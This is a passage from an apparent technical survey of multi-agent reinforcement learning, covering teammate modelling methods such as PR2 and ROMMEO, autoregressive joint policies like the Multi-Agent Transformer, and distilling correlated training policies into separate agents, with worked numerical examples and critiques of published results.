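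More experience does not correct the mistake. The Q-values are already right, because help after the risky action does pay 4, so the predicted probability of help would stay at 0.98 even if the teammate refused a thousand times. The prediction does change with the units of reward. If the designer divides every payoff by ten, the same formula gives help a probability of about 0.60, although the teammate has not changed.

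### When the optimistic belief is correct

PR2's model is exactly right if the teammate sees agent i's action, values every outcome as agent i does, and chooses by softmax at the same temperature. Such a teammate, which earns the same 4 or 0 as agent i, helps after 98 per cent of risky actions. A teammate that always picks its best action helps every time, so the model only slightly underestimates how often it helps.

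A teammate with the same reward doesn't always need to see agent i's action to choose its own. In the risky and safe example, helping doesn't reduce the reward if agent i plays safe and adds 4 if agent i takes the risk, so the teammate should help either way. A help rate of 30 per cent would have to come from something else, such as a different reward, a fault or incomplete training.

In the two-door example, sharing a reward does not ensure that the robots coordinate. Each robot's model predicts that the other robot will take the free door with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, whichever door the first robot picks. Both doors therefore look equally good, so each robot chooses at random. They collide half the time, although their models predict success 73 per cent of the time. The predicted success rate is too high because each model predicts that the other robot will adjust, which neither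 robot can do.

A wrong model of the other agent can also be harmless. In the Stag Hunt game that Wen, Yang and Wang used, two agents get 4 each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both play safe. If only one hunts, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. After agent i plays safe, PR2's model predicts that the other agent will hunt with probability 0.73, because that would give agent i 3 instead of 2. An agent that saw agent i play safe and chose by softmax on its own reward would hunt with probability 0.27. With PR2's model, agent i still ranks hunting above playing safe, which is correct if the other agent can respond. Wen, Yang and Wang found that pairs of PR2 agents reached the full reward of 4, while several methods without this kind of reasoning got stuck at the safe reward of 2 or between 2 and 4.

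### PR2's experiments

The clearest success for optimism came in a game with two peaks, the Max of Two Quadratics. Two agents each choose a number between −10 and 10, and both receive the higher of two quantities:

f₁ = 0.8 · [−((a₁ + 5)/3)² − ((a₂ + 5)/3)²]

f₂ = −(a₁ − 5)² − (a₂ − 5)² + 10

The reward has a wide peak of height 0 at (−5, −5) and a narrow peak of height 10 at (5, 5). The agents start at (0, 0), where the slope leads to the lower peak. While agent 2 stays at 0, agent 1's reward keeps falling as agent 1 moves right from 0 to 10. If agent 1 instead assumes agent 2 will make its best reply, the reward it expects starts to rise once it passes about 1.3. A little exploration is then enough to find the slope to the higher peak.

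Wen and colleagues found that pairs of PR2-AC agents reached the higher peak. Multi-agent soft Q-learning occasionally reached it too, but every other method they tested ended at the lower peak. When both agents use PR2, the belief is partly self-fulfilling, because each agent moves towards 5 as the other's model predicted.

They also paired PR2-AC with agents trained by four other algorithms, and no pair reached the higher peak. With partners that took the other agent into account during learning, the pair settled on the lower peak. With an independent learner or multi-agent soft Q-learning, it settled on neither. Wen and colleagues attribute the failures to reach either peak to a defect in those partners' learning. PR2's model may also have contributed, since it predicted that the partner would follow agent 1 to the right, and nothing in particular led these partners to do so. The runs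 can't separate the two explanations, but they show that PR2's best result depended on the partner.

In a simulated navigation task, where three agents share a reward for covering three landmarks without colliding, PR2-AC scored higher than all the baselines. In competitive tasks it beat every opponent except MADDPG, which trains each agent with a value function that takes all agents' actions as input. PR2-AC did worst in a task where two agents try to hide from an adversary which landmark is the target. Wen and colleagues think MADDPG had an unfair advantage because its value function had full access to PR2's policies during training. That is plausible, but PR2 was also predicting that an adversary would act in its favour. Wen, Yang and Wang later compared several methods on a two-agent version of the navigation task and found that all of them, including PR2, did better with copies of themselves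 than with partners trained by other methods.

The convergence proof for PR2 applies only when all agents use PR2 in a symmetric game with a single equilibrium that is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point, at which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The proof therefore does not cover the experiments on the two-door game, which has three equilibria, or the game with two peaks, both of which are equilibria.

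Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, combined PR2 with two independent learning algorithms and tested the results in eight games where each agent has its own goal, such as a guard that must keep an intruder from a target. For each game, they reported the learner and agent that met its goal most often. This was a PR2 variant in three games, all of them pursuit games, with success rates between 97 and 100 per cent. Because the comparison is based on the most successful single agent, it gives little evidence of how well PR2 agents work as a team. Adalat and colleagues also note that PR2 has no general guarantee of converging to a Nash equilibrium when several agents train neural networks at once.

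### Pulling the belief towards observed behaviour

*A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2019) introduces ROMMEO, which limits how far the teammate model can drift from what teammates have done. The method also starts from an optimistic assumption: each agent maximises the probability that its policy is optimal, given that the others' policies are optimal too. The paper points out that the others can't see agent i's conditional policy, so they may learn something quite different from what agent i's model predicts. Even a perfect response to that model can then perform badly.

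Their remedy is a penalty. At each step, agent i maximises

E[Rᵢ + α · H(π(· | s, a₋ᵢ))] − KL(ρ(· | s) ‖ P(· | s)),

where Rᵢ is the reward at that step, H is the entropy of agent i's conditional policy, α sets how much that entropy counts, and P(a₋ᵢ | s) is how often the others have taken each action in state s. The KL term grows as the teammate model ρ moves away from those frequencies. The best model under this objective is

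ρ(a₋ᵢ | s) ∝ P(a₋ᵢ | s) · (Σ exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/α))^α, with the sum over agent i's actions.

The model multiplies the observed frequency of each teammate action by a factor that grows with the reward agent i could get if the teammate took that action. In the risky and safe example, with α = 1 and an observed help rate of 30 per cent, the factor is e⁴ + e² ≈ 61.99 for help and 1 + e² ≈ 8.39 for no help. The weights are 0.3 × 61.99 = 18.60 and 0.7 × 8.39 = 5.87, so the model gives help a probability of 18.60/24.47, or about 0.76.

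That is lower than PR2's 0.98 but still far too high. An agent with this belief would value the risky action at 3.04. In this example the ratio between the two factors is e² whatever the value of α, so changing the weight on entropy would not make the belief more realistic. The agent would judge the safe action better only if the observed help rate fell below about 12 per cent, when in fact the safe action is better whenever help comes less than half the time.

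The table shows how much the agent loses with each belief if it follows its method's rule at temperature 1. In the last row, the observed frequency replaces the teammate model in ROMMEO's rule.

| Teammate model | Believed chance of help | Chance of choosing risky | Average reward at 30% help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| ROMMEO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Observed frequency | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.72 |

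Always playing safe would earn 2. Even an agent with an accurate belief earns less, because its softmax policy still chooses the risky action about a third of the time.

Some optimism can be useful when teammates are still learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) names "policy drift", the change in other agents' policies while data are being collected, as one of the main difficulties in modelling them. Suppose a teammate helped in 10 per cent of its first 1,000 attempts and 90 per cent of the next 100. Its overall frequency of helping is 17 per cent, but ROMMEO's formula turns this into a belief of about 0.61, which is closer to its current behaviour. The correction works here because the teammate became more helpful. If it had become less helpful, the correction would have made the error worse.

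Tian and colleagues tested ROMMEO on the climbing game, a standard test of coordination with three actions per agent. The agents get 11 points if both choose A and 7 if both choose B, but lose 30 if one chooses A and the other B. Against a teammate that chooses at random, A loses 6.3 points on average, while the cautious action C gains 1.7, so learners tend to abandon A early. ROMMEO agents settled on A more often than agents trained with PR2 or three older methods. Each ROMMEO agent's model gave A a high probability before the other agent had learned to choose it. This made A seem worth trying, so both agents learned to choose it and the prediction came true.

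On the game with two peaks, ROMMEO's neural-network version reached the higher peak in fewer steps than PR2-AC. The agents in all these tests learned alongside others using the same algorithm. Tian and colleagues proved that ROMMEO converges to the best solution of its own objective, but they note that whether the team finds the best outcome of the game also depends on how the others learn. They left partners trained by other methods to future work.

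### Learning from recorded teams

CoDAIL trains agents to interact the way an existing team does when there is no reward signal, only recordings of the team at work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, built it on generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell recorded behaviour from the learner's. The learner gets reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as recorded.

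In CoDAIL, each agent has its own discriminator, a conditional policy π(aᵢ | s, a₋ᵢ) and a teammate model. The discriminator takes the state and the joint action as input. The agent trains the teammate model by supervised learning to predict the other agents' actions. It then samples a prediction from this model, chooses its own action in response, and improves its policy using the discriminator's score. Unlike in PR2 and ROMMEO, the teammate model doesn't use the agent's reward or Q-values. If the others help 30 per cent of the time, a model with enough data predicts that they will help with a probability of 30 per cent.

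CoDAIL still assumes rationality, but of the team in the recordings. Liu and colleagues prove that their objective treats the recorded policies as an ε-Nash equilibrium under some unknown reward, meaning that no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy alone. This assumption rules out very little until something else narrows down the reward, because any behaviour would be an equilibrium if every outcome had the same reward.

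Liu and colleagues tested CoDAIL on four simulated tasks, with 200 recorded episodes for each. The most useful comparison is with NC-DAIL, which has the same structure but uses product policies. The table gives the difference in reward between the learned agents and the recorded ones, with standard deviations, and the KL divergence between the positions they visited. Lower is better for both measures.

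| Task | Reward gap, CoDAIL | Reward gap, NC-DAIL | Position divergence, CoDAIL | Position divergence, NC-DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | 0.63 ± 0.69 | 0.69 ± 0.60 | 6.4 | 38.0 |
| Cooperative navigation | 6.25 ± 2.78 | 6.91 ± 3.97 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Keep-away | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 1.81 ± 1.70 | 3.1 | 46.6 |
| Predator and prey | 10.5 ± 6.8 | 27.6 ± 14.6 | 8.6 | 16.7 |

On the cooperative tasks, the differences in reward are much smaller than the spread between runs. CoDAIL's advantage is clearer on the competitive tasks and in the position results, although the position results come from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues suggest that conflicting goals make interactions more complicated, which gives the conditional policy more to capture.

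It is less clear that correlation explains the advantage. The recordings came from agents that Liu and colleagues had trained with the same kind of teammate models and conditional policies, which probably favoured CoDAIL. Those agents also acted separately on their own predictions, so given the state, their recorded behaviour should follow a product policy, which NC-DAIL could in principle have matched. Only one agent moves in the communication task, yet the gap in positions there is among the largest. The conditional form may have been easier to train, or better able to represent an agent that switches between several distinct responses.

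A recording of a team contains the agents' actions, so a method that interprets the team instead of imitating it doesn't need to predict them. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) uses recorded actions to work out which agents are on a team and what they are trying to do. For each candidate team and goal, a trained policy gives the probability of every observed action, given what earlier teammates chose at the same step. The best explanation is the team and goal that make the recorded actions most probable.

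### Predicting unfamiliar teammates

A teammate model trained with one team may be of little use with another. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with MRDG, a method for adapting to teammates and opponents the agent has never met. MRDG trains one agent with a varied pool of teammates and opponents and stores examples of their behaviour. In a new situation, the agent retrieves relevant examples, and a second network uses them to generate the parameters of the agent's policy. In tests on StarCraft, the cooking game Overcooked and a set of mixed-motive games, MRDG did better than earlier methods with unfamiliar teammates and opponents.

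Unlike PR2's formula, MRDG bases its predictions on real behaviour, but they are still somewhat optimistic. The retrieval step looks for teammate behaviour that earned high rewards and opponent behaviour that earned low rewards. The agent could therefore expect too much help from a new teammate that resembles the stored examples but performs less well.

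## Policies that see the actions already chosen

An agent doesn't have to predict a teammate's action if the teammate chooses first and shares its choice. The agents decide one after another, each taking the earlier choices into account, but they can still act at the same time.

### Sampling a joint action one agent at a time

For n agents, the chain rule splits a joint policy into n conditional policies:

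π(a₁, …, aₙ | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

To draw a joint action, agent 1 samples from its own policy, agent 2 samples given a₁, agent 3 samples given a₁ and a₂, and so on. Every joint action then has the same probability as under the joint policy on the left.

Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and sampling from them directly requires a probability for each. Sampling in sequence takes only five lists of ten probabilities, or 50 numbers, because each agent needs only the list that applies to the actions already chosen. With ten agents, direct sampling requires ten billion probabilities, while sampling in sequence takes 100.

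The saving applies to making a decision, but not to storing the policy in a table. Agent 5 would need a separate list of action probabilities for each of the 10,000 combinations of earlier actions, and the five agents together would need 11,111 lists. Each list has nine free numbers because its probabilities add up to 1. That makes 99,999 free numbers, the same as in a table of the joint policy. Practical methods avoid the table by training a neural network that takes the earlier actions as input and generalises across combinations.

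Sequential choice takes time and communication. If each choice takes 10 milliseconds, five agents need 50 milliseconds to settle on a joint action, compared with 10 if they choose in parallel. If the agents run on separate machines and each sends its choice to every later agent, a team of five needs 10 messages per step, a team of ten needs 45 and a team of a hundred needs 4,950.

### The Multi-Agent Transformer

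*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known policy of this kind, the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT). (Muning Wen led this work, and Ying Wen led the work on PR2.) A transformer is a neural network first designed to translate text. MAT uses one to turn a sequence of observations into a sequence of actions.

The method rests on a way of dividing credit among agents. Let Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) be the expected return if the first m agents take the given actions and the rest follow their current policies. With no actions given, this is the value of the state, V(s). The advantage of agent m's action is the amount it adds:

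Aₘ = Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) − Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

When we add up the advantages of all the agents, the intermediate terms cancel:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) − V(s).

Suppose the two robots at the doors each toss a coin, so V is 0.5. If robot 1 goes left, the expected score is still 0.5, so robot 1's advantage is 0. Robot 2's advantage is then 0.5 if it goes right, which raises the score to 1, and −0.5 if it goes left, which lowers the score to 0.

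Wen and colleagues point out that if each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action is sure to beat the team's current average. By choosing in turn, the five agents in the earlier example would search 50 individual actions instead of 100,000 joint ones. But a joint action that beats the average can still be far from the best. In the climbing game, two agents that choose at random average a reward of −3.4. Against a random teammate, agent 1 prefers the safer action C, which averages 1.7, to A. Agent 2's best reply is also C, for a reward of 5. Both advantages are positive, at 5.1 and 3.3, but the team would get 11 if both chose A. Agent 1 has a reason to choose A only once agent 2 has learned to respond to A with A.

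MAT chooses a joint action as follows:

1. An encoder takes in the observations of all the agents. It uses attention, a mechanism that gives each part of the input a learned weight, to produce one encoded observation per agent that also reflects what the others see.
2. A decoder takes the encoded observations and a start symbol, and outputs a probability for each of agent 1's actions. The program samples one of them.
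3. The sampled action goes back into the decoder, which outputs the probabilities for agent 2. A mask keeps the decoder from using the actions of later agents.
4. The process repeats until every agent has an action, and then all of them act at once.

Training doesn't need this loop because the recorded data already contain every agent's action, so the network can compute all the conditional probabilities in parallel. Wen and colleagues train the decoder with the same clipped objective as MAPPO, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one update. They train the encoder to estimate the value of the state.

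MAT was tested on 15 StarCraft maps against MAPPO and MAT-Dec, a version of MAT that keeps the encoder for training but gives each agent a separate policy. MAT won more often than MAT-Dec on ten maps and tied on five. On one of the hardest maps, it won 96.5 per cent of games, compared with 85.3 for MAT-Dec and 84.3 for MAPPO. The comparison with MAT-Dec doesn't isolate the value of seeing earlier actions because, as Amato explains, each MAT-Dec agent sees only its own observation and so loses its teammates' observations as well as their actions. Amato also notes that people often describe MAT as a method for decentralised execution, although it needs central execution because its agents use each other's observations and actions.

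Researchers also disagree about whether MAT's updates can lower the expected return. Wen and colleagues state that they never do, a guarantee they take from HAPPO, an earlier algorithm that updates agents one at a time. Amato replies that nobody has proved this for MAT. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Backpropagation Through Agents*, also doubt it, because MAT doesn't update its agents in sequence.

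Liu and Liu (2024) raise a different objection in *JointPPO*. The theory gives each agent its own advantage, but MAT's training uses the joint advantage for every agent. When the robots collide, robot 1 gets −0.5 although its own choice had an advantage of 0. They believe this biases the learning. In a policy gradient without clipping, however, the difference would average out, because the advantages of earlier agents don't depend on what agent m does, and those of later agents average to zero once agent m has chosen. The joint advantage would still add noise, which clipping could turn into some bias.

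JointPPO treats the team as a single agent. It uses a modified version of MAT's network but multiplies the agents' conditional probabilities together and clips the change in the resulting joint probability once, whereas MAT clips each agent's change separately. Clipping the joint probability is a tighter limit because if ten agents each raise the probability of their action by 5 per cent, the probability of the joint action rises by 63 per cent.

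JointPPO had the highest win rate on seven of nine StarCraft maps, and MAT had the highest on the other two. On a difficult map with a mixed team of ten units, JointPPO won 97 per cent of games, MAPPO 89 and MAT 88. Small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is better, because MAT's results vary between papers. On a map where five marines face six, MAT's win rate was 90.6 per cent in Wen and colleagues' tests and 72.8 per cent in Liu and Liu's.

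### Using fewer links

MAT and JointPPO let every agent see all earlier choices. An agent may only need to see a few of them, such as those of its neighbours. Chen and Zhang describe who sees whom with a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows point from each agent to the agents that see its action. The arrows cannot form a loop, since two agents that waited for each other would never choose. If pa(i) stands for the agents whose actions agent i sees, the joint policy is

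π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s, a_pa(1)) · … · πₙ(aₙ | s, a_pa(n)).

Without arrows, this is a product policy. With every possible arrow, it can be any joint policy. The number of arrows determines how many messages the team sends, and the longest chain of arrows determines how long it waits. For ten agents:

| Who sees whom | Messages per step | Rounds of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone | 0 | 1 |
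| Each agent sees the one before it | 9 | 10 |
| Nine agents see the same first agent | 9 | 2 |
| Two groups of five, full links within each | 20 | 5 |
| Each agent sees all earlier ones | 45 | 10 |

Chen and Zhang prove that gradient ascent on such a policy converges to a Nash equilibrium among the conditional policies for any fixed graph. The proof assumes that the agents see the full state and use tabular softmax policies, with exact gradients and small steps. It also assumes that every state keeps a positive probability of occurring, that rewards are bounded and that the policies converge. Reaching the optimum requires a full graph and continued visits to every combination of state and earlier actions.

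An equilibrium can be poor, so the choice of graph matters. Chen and Zhang tested fixed graphs on a game in which each agent has a state of 0 or 1, controls it with 90 per cent reliability, and earns more when more of the team is in the same state. Averaged over 50 runs, a graph linking the agents in a line did about as well as a full graph in a team of five, but did poorly in a team of three.

They therefore also trained a network to choose the graph from the agents' current observations. They tested it on Aloha, a game in which ten islands in a two-by-five grid each decide whether to send a radio message. The team earns 0.1 for each message that gets through and loses 10 when neighbours' messages collide. The learned graph used between 50 and 62 per cent of the possible links and did about as well as a full graph, and both beat a product policy. But linked islands shared their observations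 as well as their actions, so the gain may not come from the actions alone. The network that chooses the graph also needs every agent's observations, so the method still relies on central information even when the graph is sparse.

### When a sparse graph is enough

A team with few links can still reach the global optimum if it meets the condition from Ding and colleagues described earlier. The joint value must be a sum over pairs of agents, which are joined in a coordination graph:

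Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ), with the sum over all joined pairs.

A second graph, the action dependency graph, shows whose actions each agent sees. Each agent must see the actions of exactly those earlier agents that the first graph joins to it or to at least one later agent.

Agent i needs to see the actions already chosen by the neighbours of later agents because it has to anticipate how those later agents will respond. Suppose agent 3 shares payoff terms with agents 1 and 2. Agent 3's best reply depends on both of their actions, so agent 2 has to see agent 1's action to work out what its own choice will lead to. The proof works backwards from the last agent, which can pick the best reply because it sees everything that affects its part of the value. The agent before it can then treat this reply as known, and so on back to the first agent, whose best choice gives the best joint action.

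The result also requires each agent's reply to be optimal for every combination of actions it might see, including combinations that never occur under the current policy. This is similar to Chen and Zhang's requirement of continued visits. Ding and colleagues meet the requirement with a table-based algorithm that updates the reply to every combination in turn. They prove that the algorithm reaches the optimum in a finite number of steps if the best reply is always unique. The agents must also see the full state, and the value must be a sum over pairs. The value is exactly such a sum if, for example, the rewards and the transition probabilities are both sums over the same pairs, which is a strong requirement for the transitions.

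The researchers tested the condition on one-step games with star, ring, tree and mesh-shaped coordination graphs, where each agent had five actions. In their ring of five agents, the team scores 5 if everyone chooses the first action, and no agent can improve on that alone. The best joint action scores 14.1. Across the games, policies with the required links and policies with all links reached the optimum, while policies without links often got stuck below it.

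The results on larger tasks were more modest. In a simulated road network with nine traffic signals, policies with links learned faster but ended only slightly ahead of policies without them. Ding and colleagues suggest that signals that observe only their own junction cannot make much use of their neighbours' actions. On a hard StarCraft map, the true coordination graph is unknown, so they had to make one up. QMIX with a sparse set of links did better than ordinary QMIX in ten runs, but QMIX with all links did worse, perhaps because it needs more data.

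### Who chooses first

If every agent sees all earlier actions and the agents share a view of the state, any order of choice can represent any joint policy. With sparse links, the order determines how many links the team needs. Suppose four agents each share a payoff term with a central agent but not with one another. If the central agent chooses first, the other four only have to see its action, which takes four links. If it chooses last, every agent must see all the earlier actions, which takes ten. Finding the order with the fewest links is NP-complete, so Ding and colleagues use a shortcut that fills the order from the back, each time picking the agent that leaves the fewest earlier actions for the later agents to see.

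The order in which agents choose also matters when they have private information. The two rescuers from the earlier example lose 20 points if they enter different doors. If one rescuer's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the other's is right 60 per cent of the time, the better-informed rescuer should go first. When the second rescuer copies the first, the team expects 6 points in this order and 2 in the reverse order.

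MAT avoids this issue because its encoder gives every agent all the observations. This may explain why Liu and Liu found that order made little difference to JointPPO, which has the same kind of encoder. On the map with ten mixed units, they compared an order based on unit type, its reverse, a random order and an order from a learned graph. All four reached similar win rates. Training with the learned order took slightly fewer games but much more computation.

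The order in which agents choose actions could still affect how easily a network learns, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a key modelling choice for MAT. In *AOAD-MAT* (2025), the designer picks the first agent, and the network learns to predict, after each choice, which agent should go next.

### Splitting the team

Waiting times grow with team size even in a sparse graph if the agents form one long chain. *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the agents into subteams. Each agent sees all earlier choices within its subteam and none outside it, so the subteams can choose in parallel.

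This loses nothing if the task itself splits in the same way. Suppose we can write the reward and the transition probabilities as sums of K parts, one for each subteam, with errors of at most ε_r and ε_P. Chen and colleagues prove that gradient ascent then finds a policy whose return falls short of the optimum by at most

ε + 2K · [ε_r/(1 − γ) + γ|S|ε_P/(1 − γ)²],

where |S| is the number of states and ε is as small as we like, given enough steps. The theorem assumes tables, exact gradients, a fully visible state, rewards between 0 and 1, and a positive chance of visiting every state.

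The proof also doesn't have to assume that the team keeps trying every combination of earlier actions. In earlier work, Chen and Zhang needed this assumption, though their own experiments violated it. The newer method guarantees it by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. When the whole team forms one subteam, both errors are zero and gradient ascent gets as close to the optimum as we like.

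With smaller subteams, the guarantee takes fewer steps to reach. The main term in the number of steps grows with the square of Σ(2^size − 1) over the subteams. For ten agents, this sum is 1,023 with one team and 15 with five pairs, so the main term is about 4,650 times smaller for the pairs. But smaller subteams also tend to have larger errors, and the bound is so sensitive to these errors that it guarantees little unless the task splits almost perfectly. With two subteams, 32 states and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a shortfall of 115, although no policy could earn more than 10.

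Experiments suggest that subteams can be useful well outside that range. In the game about matching states, a team of five did best with either full links or a split into one and four, followed by a split into two and three, and then a product policy. The estimated transition errors followed the same order: almost 0 for full links, 0.34 for the split into one and four, 0.48 for the split into two and three, and 0.60 for the product policy. However, the split into two and three had the largest estimated reward error. With three agents, a product policy did slightly better than a split into one and two, despite its larger errors.

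For larger tasks, Chen and colleagues build the subteams from the agents' positions. Each agent starts alone, and the program repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average until it reaches a fixed limit on links. In a test with 15 predators chasing prey and at most 50 of the 105 possible links, distance-based subteams earned the most reward over ten runs, and full links earned the least. Random links did about as well as none, so the gain came from linking the right agents. In Aloha, with 10 of 45 possible links, all the methods ended up about equal, but full links and distance-based subteams learned fastest.

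### Sharing context instead of actions

*Action-Graph Policies* introduces a method of the same name that lets agents coordinate without waiting for one another. Its graph has a node for every action of every agent, so five agents with ten actions each have 50 nodes. Each node starts with the agent's observation and the identity of the action. The nodes then exchange information through attention, and each agent combines the results from its own nodes into a summary κᵢ, called its coordination context. All the agents then choose at once:

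π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o₁, κ₁) · … · πₙ(aₙ | oₙ, κₙ),

where oᵢ is agent i's observation and o stands for all of them together.

The paper proves that these policies include every policy in which agents use only their own observations, as well as some others. They can therefore come at least as close, in KL divergence, as policies that use only observations to any central policy that gives every joint action a positive probability. In some tasks, they can come closer.

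However, the comparison is with agents that cannot share observations. Once we know everyone's observations, the contexts are fixed and the formula is a product policy. To show that the method can reproduce an even mix of joint actions, the proof assumes that the agents share a random draw, which the attention network doesn't provide by itself. Another proof, about the limits of independent agents, compares them with a policy that has access to a hidden state, which the agents couldn't observe even if they exchanged all their observations.

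The main experiment has the same ambiguity. Six agents each receive a private number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest numbers act and the others wait. Agents that all act when their own number passes the same threshold can succeed at most 33 per cent of the time. Action-graph policies succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time, and the other methods between 23 and 45 per cent. An agent that knew all six numbers could solve the task by checking whether its own was in the top two, without any correlation beyond the shared observations. Removing the connections between agents reduced performance to the level of the other methods, as it would if the benefit came from sharing the numbers. Action-graph policies also had the highest final return in all six simulated movement and communication tasks tested.

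### Feedback from later agents

In an autoregressive policy, information about actions flows from earlier agents to later ones. Li and colleagues argue that information should also flow back from later agents to earlier ones during training. In ordinary training, agent 1 learns by trial and error how agent 2 responds, using the returns that follow each action. Backpropagation Through Agents adds a direct signal by computing how the probability of agent 2's action would change if agent 1's action changed slightly.

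To compute this, the method writes agent 1's sampled action as a function of its policy parameters and separate random noise, a technique called the reparameterisation trick. It can then use the chain rule to calculate how agent 2's response changes with agent 1's parameters. Each agent's update has an own-learning term, which is the usual policy gradient, and a peer-learning term, which accounts for the later agents' responses. The agents choose actions from first to last but update from last to first, so each learns from the updated policies of those after it.

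Adding the two terms gives later responses extra weight. Suppose agent 1 draws a number from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. Agent 2 then draws a number from a normal distribution centred on agent 1's number, also with variance 1, and the reward is agent 2's number. Raising θ by 1 raises the expected reward by 1, so the true gradient is 1. The usual policy gradient already gives 1 because it averages over agent 2's responses, and the peer-learning term adds another 1. The extra weight may help when agents must learn to rely on each other's responses, but the combined update is no longer the exact gradient of the return.

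Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on the climbing game and on a penalty game with three actions per agent. In the penalty game, the team gets 10 if one agent chooses A and the other C, 2 if both choose B, and −100 if both choose A or both choose C. Their algorithm was the only one to find the best outcome in both games. An autoregressive version of MAPPO failed, even though agent 2 could see agent 1's choice. It reached the optimum once the researchers converted agent 1's action into a longer vector before giving it to the network. So part of the problem was how the network received the action, and changing the gradient doesn't directly address that.

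In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues instead stop gradients from passing through the actions an agent sees. They report that this makes training more stable and gives each agent the right credit. The two groups used different tasks and algorithms, so their results don't settle which approach is better.

### Relying on the action an agent sees

All the methods in which agents see earlier choices assume that teammates will execute the actions the agents see. This is always true during training in a simulator, because the program samples an action, passes it to the later agents and then executes it. With MAT and JointPPO, it stays true in use as long as the robots carry out the commands they receive. With the sparser graphs, Chen and Zhang point out that separate agents may have to send their intended actions to one another. Each message must then also arrive intact and on time,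 and the sender must not switch to a different action.

A conditional policy has no built-in check that the action an agent sees is the one its teammate chose. Suppose robot 2 has learned to take whichever door robot 1 doesn't announce, and one announcement in ten arrives with the wrong door. The robots then collide 10 per cent of the time, even though both follow their policies correctly. They would never collide under a product policy that always sends robot 1 left and robot 2 right, because that policy doesn't use the message. Errors are more likely in longer chains. If ten agents each copy the one before and each message is independently correct 99 per cent of the time, all nine messages are correct only 91 per cent of the time. A teammate that deliberately reports a false action can cause the same failures.

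Action-graph policies avoid this assumption because agents never see each other's chosen actions. They depend instead on the observations teammates contribute to the shared context, so a faulty sensor on one agent can change what all the others do.

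## Training with correlation and acting separately

Several methods train a team with a correlated joint policy and then give each agent a separate policy to act with. If every agent sees the full state, the team needn't lose any reward by switching to separate policies, because some product policy is always optimal. However, agents that copy the correlated policy don't always end up with an optimal product policy.

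### Why copying can fail

The usual way to copy a policy is distillation, in which student policies learn to imitate a teacher. Suppose the teacher is a joint policy that splits its exits evenly between (left, right) and (right, left), and the students are two robots that act separately. The result depends on which way round training measures the KL divergence:

- KL(teacher ‖ students) is lowest when each robot matches the teacher's overall frequency for each door. Both robots then toss coins and collide half the time.
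- KL(students ‖ teacher) is infinite if the students ever collide, because the teacher never does. The students settle on one clean exit and always succeed.

The remaining divergence is one bit in both cases, so its size alone doesn't show whether the students can do the task. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a paper on path planning for many robots, calls this divergence irreducible error because more training can't remove it.

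Continuous actions can make copying worse. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2025) distils a generative model of joint actions, the teacher, into separate student policies, which choose actions about 14.5 times faster than methods based on diffusion models. The students are trained to minimise the squared distance to the teacher's actions. If left is −1 and right is 1, a robot that can't tell which the teacher chose learns to output 0 and heads for the wall between the doors. Lee and colleagues prove that a small distillation loss keeps the students' joint distribution close to the teacher's, but the loss can't become small in this example.

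### MACPF

In *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, Wang, Ye and Lu (2022) use multi-agent conditional policy factorisation (MACPF) to train the correlated policy and the separate ones together. During training, the team follows a dependent joint policy, in which each agent sees the choices of the agents before it. The agents also learn an independent counterpart, which is a product policy. For the two doors, each cell below gives two probabilities, first under the dependent policy and then under an independent counterpart that scores equally well.

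| | Robot 2 left | Robot 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 left** | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 1 |
| **Robot 1 right** | 0.5 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The dependency correction is the difference between the two policies, here −0.5 for (left, right) and +0.5 for (right, left). It moves probability between two joint actions of equal value, so removing it does not change the expected return.

Wang and colleagues prove that every dependent joint policy has an independent counterpart with the same value in every state. In any state, the dependent policy's value lies between the values of its best and worst joint actions. An independent policy can choose either of these actions with certainty. If the agents gradually change their separate probabilities from one joint action to the other, the expected value changes continuously, so at some point it equals the dependent policy's value.

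The proof assumes that all agents see the full state and share one reward. The result can fail when agents have private information, as it does for the two rescuers, who score higher when one can copy the other.

In the neural-network version, each agent has an independent part, which scores its actions from the state, and a correction, which also uses the earlier agents' actions. The dependent policy is the softmax of the sum of the two sets of scores. It collects the data used to train both policies, but each training objective updates only its own part. After training, the agents discard the corrections.

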